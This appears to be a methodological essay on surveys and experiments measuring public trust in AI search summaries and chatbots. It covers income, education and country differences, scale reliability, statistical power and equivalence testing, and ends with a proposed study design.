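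Trust in AI summaries varied more by income than by party in Pew's 2025 survey. Among people who had seen the summaries, 63% of upper-income respondents had at least some trust in them, compared with 53% of middle-income and 50% of lower-income respondents. The figures for Republicans and Democrats were 54% and 53%. The income gap could reflect education, the kind of work people do or how often they use AI, but the published percentages don't separate these factors.

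Education can also affect trust in opposite ways. College graduates are more likely than other Americans to see AI summaries often (57% compared with 38%), which gives them more chances to get used to them. But knowing more about AI may reduce trust. The nine-country survey tested AI literacy with 52 true-or-false statements. According to fg-zettelkasten, people with higher scores were more aware of AI tools, but they used and trusted AI slightly less than lower scorers with the same awareness. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for this difference.

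### Trusting AI more, or trusting search answers more

Li and Aral report from an experiment with nine search answers that trust in AI search varied with people's education, industry and experience with generative AI, as well as by topic. As reported, these are differences in the level of trust, so they don't show whether the effect of the AI label also differed.

Frequent users of AI may trust AI answers more than other people do simply because they are less critical of search answers in general. Suppose they give answers labelled as AI an average of 5.6 out of 7, and people who never use AI give them 5.0. If each group's average stays the same when people are told that AI did not write the answers, the label has no effect on either group. To show that frequent users have a more favourable attitude to AI in particular, researchers would have to find that the AI label lowers their ratings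 less than it lowers those of non-users, or raises them.

Li and Aral's experiment could detect only large differences of this kind. After correcting for the nine ratings from each person, the average difference between the AI and traditional search groups has a standard error of about 0.039 points. Splitting the participants into two equal halves, such as those with and without a degree, doubles the standard error to 0.078 for the difference between the halves' label effects. That difference would have to be about 0.22 points, five times the average effect observed, for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a smaller group, such as people who work in technology, it would have to be larger still.

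Differences by party are especially easy to misread in this experiment because more than half of the questions were about disputed policies. A Democrat and a Republican who trust AI equally could rate the answer on gun control very differently because one of them agrees with it. Differences by topic are also easy to misread because each topic had only one answer. Participants found the answer on climate change the most credible, but this may reflect that particular text more than how credible they find AI on climate change.

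Li and Aral found that explaining the system raised credibility among people who had never used generative AI, but this effect came from the explanation rather than the AI label.

### Why countries differ

Across six countries in 2025, trust in ChatGPT ranged from 20% in the UK to 37% in Argentina. Denmark (32%) and Japan (31%) were above the six-country average, and the US and France (both 27%) were slightly below it. The UK was the only country where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

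How often people see AI answers in search doesn't appear to explain the differences in trust between countries. In the UK, 64% of people had seen one in the past week, among the highest shares, but trust in ChatGPT was the lowest. In France, where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews, only 29% had seen one, but ChatGPT was as widely trusted as in the US, where 61% had. Six countries are too few to rule out a weaker link.

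General optimism about AI may explain more. People in Argentina and Japan were more positive than the others on most of the survey's questions about AI, not only those about trust. This could reflect real differences in opinion or a greater willingness to give favourable answers in surveys. Denmark is an exception, since Danes were less optimistic about AI in general but trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the Japanese did.

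How much people trust other sources is also relevant to how they use AI. In Denmark, 72% of people trusted the news, 40 points more than trusted ChatGPT. In Argentina, only 31% trusted the news, and more people trusted ChatGPT. Argentines who check a chatbot's answer against a newspaper may therefore trust the newspaper no more than the chatbot.

Country rankings, like national percentages, depend on the question asked. Jarboe reports that the US ranked last for trust in AI search among the 19 markets in YouGov's study. In the 2025 survey, though, Americans trusted ChatGPT more than British people did.

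### Health, politics and news

In the six-country survey, people's trust in AI search answers depended on the topic. Many said they treated AI answers about health or politics as a first pass, then checked them against other sources. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' survey, Americans were least comfortable using an AI model for medical questions.

In the 2026 figures, trust among users hardly varied by task (76% for advice, 75% for factual questions and 72% for news), which seems to conflict with this. But each figure covers only people who had used AI for that task, and people who doubt AI on news mostly won't ask it for news. In the six countries with data since 2024, 20% of people had used AI for advice in the past week, 18% for factual questions and 9% for news. These usage figures may reflect caution about a topic more clearly than the trust ratings do.

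Elections may be another example. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot about that year's elections. Some of the other 92% may distrust chatbots on politics, but others may not have wanted any information or have got it elsewhere out of habit. A pollster could separate these groups by asking everyone, including people who have never used AI for politics, how much they would trust its answer to the same specific question.

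Search engines are still a common place to check political and other news. Seven in ten Americans get news from them at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to see whether it is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). Some people now also use chatbots to check news. In the Digital News Report, a third of those who get news from chatbots had asked one how reliable a news source was.

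The same survey asked people why they click through from a chatbot, a search engine or social media to the original story. The most common reason for all three was wanting more detail, given by 51% of chatbot users and 59% of search users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source. They may be more suspicious of chatbots than of links, or they may be more careful in general, since people who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news.

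### Does using AI build trust?

In the Digital News Report, people who use chatbots for news are more than twice as likely as non-users to trust them. Countries with higher trust in chatbots also tend to have higher use, and both links are stronger than the equivalent ones for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people currently have to choose to get news from a chatbot, whereas they often come across news on social media by accident. If so, people use chatbots for news because they already trust them.

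But as with Yazan and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT and Google users, experience could also build trust, or enthusiasm for technology could increase both use and trust. Disappointed users who quit would also widen the trust gap between users and non-users, because they would then count as non-users.

Noticing mistakes does not always deter people from getting news from chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news this way say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. If 72% of them trusted the answers, as in the nine-country figure for news users, at least 29% would both trust the answers and see errors in them. They may trust chatbots because they believe they can spot the errors, a possibility worth testing.

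Yearly polls of different people can't show whether trust or use comes first, even when they ask the same questions. Weekly use of AI in the six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026, so each year's users include many newcomers. If, for example, 75% of the 2025 users trusted AI and all of them kept using it, but only 50% of the newcomers trusted it, trust among users would fall to 67% in 2026 without anyone having changed their mind. A pollster might wrongly conclude that experience was making people more sceptical.

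Surveys can avoid this mistake by asking the same people about use and trust, then repeating the questions a year later. If trust leads to use, non-users who trusted AI in the first survey should be more likely to have started using it by the second than those who didn't. If use builds trust, trust should have risen more among people who started using AI than among those who still don't use it. Researchers should also keep surveying people who quit, to find out how much of the gap comes from disappointed users leaving.

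Pew could run such a study by surveying many of the same people again, because its respondents belong to a panel whose members have agreed to take surveys regularly. If weekly use rose by 17 points in a year, as it did across the six countries, a group of 5,000 panel members would include about 850 new users. Assuming that a quarter of people change their answer about trust between surveys, that would be enough to detect an extra rise in trust of about six percentage points among the new users. Such a rise would be small compared with the 27-point gap between users and non-users in the Digital News Report.

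Following the same people over time would not rule out every other explanation, because a new job could lead someone both to start using AI and to trust it more. Researchers could address this problem by offering a random half of non-users free access to a chatbot and help using it, then comparing trust in the two halves several months later. The experiment with Google's AI Mode comes closest so far, and it found lower trust after a week, but it took away people's ordinary search page. An offer that people could decline would better test how trust develops when they choose to use AI.

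## What the questionnaires fail to measure

Most questionnaires in this field are consistent, meaning that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. This could be because the items measure credibility or trust, or just because people liked the tool. Surveying the same people every year would show how their answers change, but not whether the answers are about trust. In many studies it is also unclear what people are rating, and the smaller studies are too small to detect a moderate difference.

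### What a high alpha shows

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, depends on how many items a scale has and how closely they correlate. With *k* items and an average correlation of *r* between them, the standardized version is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Li and Aral's five items had an alpha of at least 0.87, which requires an average correlation between items of about 0.57. Ten items with the same average correlation would reach 0.93. Researchers can therefore raise alpha by adding items, even ones that reword earlier items. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.98 for an 18-item scale of "cognitive" trust in AI. By the same calculation, four typical items from that scale would reach about 0.92.

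Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, tried to remove the part of alpha that comes from items with nearly the same meaning. For three items answered by 37 students, the correction lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.79, although the abstract gives the corrected value as 0.66. The example is too small to show how large the problem usually is, but credibility items such as "accurate" and "believable" also overlap in meaning.

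Cronbach's alpha rarely exposes a bad scale. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 259 credibility scales from 181 articles. Of the 192 alphas found, 189 passed the usual threshold of 0.70, and the average was 0.87. But researchers had tested only 28% of the new or adapted scales for validity, which is whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than half of the articles defined credibility.

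A scale can have an acceptable alpha and still mostly measure how much people like a system overall. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated a system's explanations of why it had marked product reviews as fake. Six scales, including trust, satisfaction and understandability, had alphas between 0.71 and 0.88, but trust had an estimated correlation of 0.95 with satisfaction and 0.97 with understandability. Correlations this high mean that the questionnaire could hardly distinguish the three, even though clear explanations may deserve more trust. A good overall impression may have raised every rating (a halo effect). The same could have happened in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Google, where ChatGPT had the higher average on all six ratings.

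### The item about bias

Factor loadings give more detail than alpha. Researchers assume that one underlying attitude affects all the items, then estimate how closely each item follows it. A standardized loading is the correlation between the item and that attitude, and its square is the share of the item's variation that the attitude accounts for. Across Li and Aral's nine questions, the loadings were:

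| Item | Lowest loading | Highest loading |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Believable | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Trustworthy | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Complete | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Biased (reversed) | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The common attitude accounts for at least 83% of the variation in "accurate" but at most 32% of the variation in "biased". Li and Aral point out that every loading passes a recommended cutoff of 0.4, and alpha stays high because the other items correlate strongly with one another. For the question on inflation, where "biased" fits worst, the loadings imply an alpha of 0.88 with "biased" included and 0.92 without it.

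The poor fit may be due to careless answering. Someone who marks 6 for all five items gets a composite of 5.2, because the 6 for "biased" is reverse-scored as a 2. The poor fit may also reflect a real difference between bias and accuracy. A reader who noticed the mistake in the answer on inflation would call the answer inaccurate but not necessarily slanted.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) argues for a third possibility, that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. The study tested the most widely used questionnaire for trust in AI, which has seven positive items and five negative ones. Its 1,485 participants watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which performed well and the other badly. A model with separate attitudes for trust and distrust fitted their ratings better than a model with a single attitude, which fitted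 poorly, but it still did not fit well by every measure. The paper's interpretation is plausible, but all the distrust items are negative, so the wording alone could have produced the split. A scale with positive and negative items for each attitude could distinguish between the two explanations.

The poor fit matters for comparisons because differences on separate items can cancel out. Suppose people rate AI answers 0.2 points lower than search results on four items but 0.8 points higher on a fifth, being unbiased. The composite scores would be identical. Mendel and colleagues' survey gives some reason to expect this pattern, since people rated chatbots as less biased than search engines but also less useful. Reporting each item separately would show these differences.

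### Other scales have other problems

Alyssa Appelman and S. Shyam Sundar's *Measuring message credibility* (2016) offers a shorter scale, on which people rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a message. This avoids the awkward item on bias and keeps to a single idea. But none of the three adjectives covers completeness, so a tetanus answer that omits the difference between countries could score well on all of them. Appelman and Sundar developed the scale for news, and it is not obvious what "authentic" means for text without a human author. Some people might rate an AI answer low on that item while believing all of it.

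Newer scales ask about AI directly, but they disagree about what trust includes:

- De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, arrived at six items in two groups, starting from a theory that divides trust into cognitive and emotional parts.
- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four parts, one of which is perceived risk.
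- *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) counts ease of use and human-likeness among its seven dimensions of trust. A study that used their average couldn't properly test whether an easier or more human-like chatbot earns more trust, because both would raise the score by definition.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a ten-item scale and tests it on 934 people. Three items cover capability and four cover warmth and social skill. The other three are conditional, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone who distrusts AI now could strongly agree with that, but the conditional items make up a third of the overall trust score. A person who averages 2 out of 5 on capability, 2 on warmth and 5 on the conditional items gets an overall score of 3, the same as someone who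 averages 4, 3 and 2.

Lai and colleagues found that people who scored higher overall used AI more often. But when they analysed the three parts together, higher scores on the conditional items were associated with less frequent use. That would make sense if these items partly measure what people think AI lacks.

### What people are rating

Even a well-built scale is hard to interpret if people don't know what it refers to. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale for trust in medical diagnostic instruments whose items referred to the health care provider. Questionnaires about AI search vary in a similar way:

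| Study | Example item | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | "I think this response is accurate" | One answer |
| Xu, Feng and Chen | "I feel I count on the provided tool when working on the tasks" | The tool in the study |
| Yazan and colleagues | "AI chatbots have integrity" | Chatbots in general |
| Lai and colleagues | "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health" | AI tools in general |

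These examples leave out the sources behind an answer and the company that makes the tool, but either can affect the ratings. Lai and colleagues interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school, one of whom distrusted generative AI because companies had trained models on artists' work without permission. That person might rate a tool low on a trust scale without doubting any of its answers.

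A list of links also has no single message to rate. Suppose a searcher would rate five results on a page 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2 for credibility, and an AI answer to the same question 5.5. If they rate the list by its average, it gets 4.4, which is 1.1 points below the AI answer. If they rate only the page they ended up using, and they chose the best one, the list scores 1.5 points above the AI answer. Participants may differ in which of these they do, and the composite doesn't show which rating method each person used.

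Li and Aral avoided this by using a single passage, but that left participants no sources to choose among. A better solution is to have everyone write down the answer they found and then rate it. Hanimann and colleagues advise researchers to make sure respondents know what they are evaluating, and note that this has become harder online, where one piece of content can have several sources. They also found researchers using the same questionnaire items for sources, media and messages, so a scale's name is a poor guide to what respondents were rating.

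### The products have changed but kept their names

The 2023 experiment compared a plain list of links with a chatbot that couldn't search the web. Google now often adds an AI summary, and many chatbots cite web pages, so a new study could use the same questionnaire and the same names for the two systems but compare different things.

AI summaries in the Google group make the gap between the tools look smaller. Suppose people rate any AI answer, including a summary, 0.5 points higher than links alone. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's 2026 audit, about 65% of question searches produced a summary. At that rate, the gap between the groups would fall to 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 points, and detecting it would take about eight times as many people as detecting the full 0.5 points. The share of searches with summaries also varies by topic. When Li and Aral ran thousands of queries in seven countries in late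 2024, summaries appeared for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries. A health study on live Google would therefore have had much more AI in its "traditional" group than a shopping study.

Researchers can remove the summaries, as Agarwal and Sen did for one group. They could also save every page participants see, so that others can check what was compared. To follow trust over several years, they could give one group the same links-only page and the same chatbot in every wave. Any change in that group's ratings would then have to come from people's attitudes.

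### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between people.) Xu, Feng and Chen had groups of 48 and 47, which gives 0.57 standard deviations. The table converts such differences into points, assuming a standard deviation of 1.2, close to the variation left over in Li and Aral's analysis, and one rating per person:

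| People per group | Smallest difference, in standard deviations | In points on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 12,000 | 0.04 | 0.043 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The last row shows the gap Li and Aral reported between AI and traditional search. Detecting that gap would take roughly 24,000 people in total, or nearly 11,000 if each gave nine ratings.

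Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With groups of 48 and 47 people, a difference must reach about 0.41 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.2, every significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true size. The 2023 differences in usefulness and enjoyment are probably real, since later studies with set tasks found similar preferences, but their size is less certain.

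### Showing that two ratings are about equal

A non-significant result doesn't show that two tools are equal, so researchers need a different method, equivalence testing. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then test whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper one, which they can do by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

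A difference can be treated as negligible if its whole interval lies within a quarter of a point of zero. Ease of use in the 2023 experiment fails this test, because the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.80 points in the chatbot's favour. Li and Aral's credibility result passes, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.11 once the standard error is corrected for repeated ratings. The choice of margin is debatable, especially when made after the results are known, but Li and Aral's experiment is better evidence that the label and layout hardly affected credibility than that people trust AI search less.

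The 2023 trust ratings are harder to judge. Xu, Feng and Chen report a difference of 0.07 points and a test statistic that together imply a standard deviation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.6 for their other five ratings. If 0.5 is right, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.24 and barely fits inside the margin. With a standard deviation of 1.3, it would run from −0.37 to 0.51, which is too wide to support the claim that people trusted the tools equally.

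The published table may contain an error, or the four trust items may not have measured the same thing, since an average of four unrelated items varies only half as much as a single item. The items covered both relying on the tool, which participants had to do, and whether its answers were reliable, so a weak relationship between them wouldn't be surprising.

Establishing equivalence takes more people than most lab studies recruit. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and no true difference, a study would need about 395 people per group for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a quarter-point margin.

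### Who takes part

Online panels are cheap and fast, but their members are used to technology. Only 9% of Li and Aral's participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults, and 85% had used generative AI. If people who don't use AI are more suspicious of it, a sample like this makes AI search look more trusted than it is. For illustration, suppose an AI label lowers ratings by 0.02 points among users and 0.17 among non-users. The average drop would be about 0.04 in a sample with 15% non-users, but about 0.10 in a population with 50% non-users.

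Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but the older people on a panel may be unusually comfortable with computers, and weighting can't correct for that. Recruiting from a random sample of postal addresses, as the British labelling experiment did, is a better remedy.

Careless participants tend to hide differences between tools, since their answers depend little on which one they used. Lai and colleagues dropped 293 of 1,227 responses for failed attention checks and other reasons. In an experiment, if one tool is more tedious and causes more people to fail the checks, excluding those people leaves groups that are no longer fully random. Xu, Feng and Chen lost 17 of their 112 participants but found no significant differences in background between the remaining groups.

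### Novelty, guessing and self-report

Novelty may have made the chatbot more enjoyable in 2023, but the effect of novelty on trust is less clear, because unfamiliar tools can also make people cautious. Behaviour can change even within one session. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw source links spent more time than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. A study with a single question would have measured only the early behaviour. The field experiments with AI Mode lasted one or two weeks, which is better but may still be too short for people to get used to a new search page.

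Participants may also guess what researchers expect and try to provide it. Li and Aral told the "traditional search" group that AI had not created the answers, which strongly hinted that the study was about AI. They also warned all participants that they might see fictitious information, which may have lowered everyone's ratings, especially in the AI groups if people already associated AI with made-up facts. For this comparison, they showed each person only one version, which makes guessing harder. Researchers could also ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

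Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Respondents can report their attitudes but not mistakes they haven't noticed, so questionnaires favour whichever tool's mistakes are harder to see. The high reliability ratings in the car-buying experiment are an example.

Some researchers have therefore added choices with real consequences, such as entrusting points to a chatbot in a game. However, people can rely on a tool without trusting it, so measuring behaviour is not a substitute for measuring attitudes.

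### A study that would avoid most of these faults

Researchers could recruit 1,500 people from a random sample of addresses and tell them only that the study is about how people look things up. They would randomly assign each person one of three tools: a page of links, the same page with an AI summary on top, or a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources. Participants would use their tool at home for a month and take a test in the first and last weeks. The researchers would save every page and answer.

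In each test, participants would answer six questions drawn from a large pool, so that no single topic or text decided the result. For one of the six, the top linked page, the summary and the chatbot's reply would all contain the same error. Participants would write down their answer and rate how accurate, complete and one-sided it was. After the last question, they would rate the tool and the company separately. The researchers would report each item as well as the averages, and explain the planted errors when the study ended.

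To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers would pay $1 for each correct answer and offer to sell participants an expert-checked answer at a random price. A participant who thinks their own answer has probability *p* of being right expects to gain by buying when the price is below (1 − *p*) × $1. If half the people in a group buy at 20 cents, a typical member puts the chance of being right at about 80%, ignoring attitudes to risk. Buying takes one click, so people who doubt an answer but find checking tedious would no longer be mistaken for people who trust it.

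The main result would be how well calibrated people's trust in each tool is, based on the gap in ratings and confidence between right and wrong answers. About 250 people per group would be enough to test whether average ratings are equivalent within a quarter of a point, even with the stricter threshold required for comparing three pairs of tools. Studying responses to errors would require more people because each person sees only one error per test. With 400 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two tools in the share of people who act on the wrong answer. Starting with 500 per group would allow for a fifth to drop out.

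An error in one of every six answers may be more than people are used to, and noticing one could make them suspicious of the rest. If researchers place the error at random in each test, they can compare people who encountered it on the first question with those who encountered it on the last.
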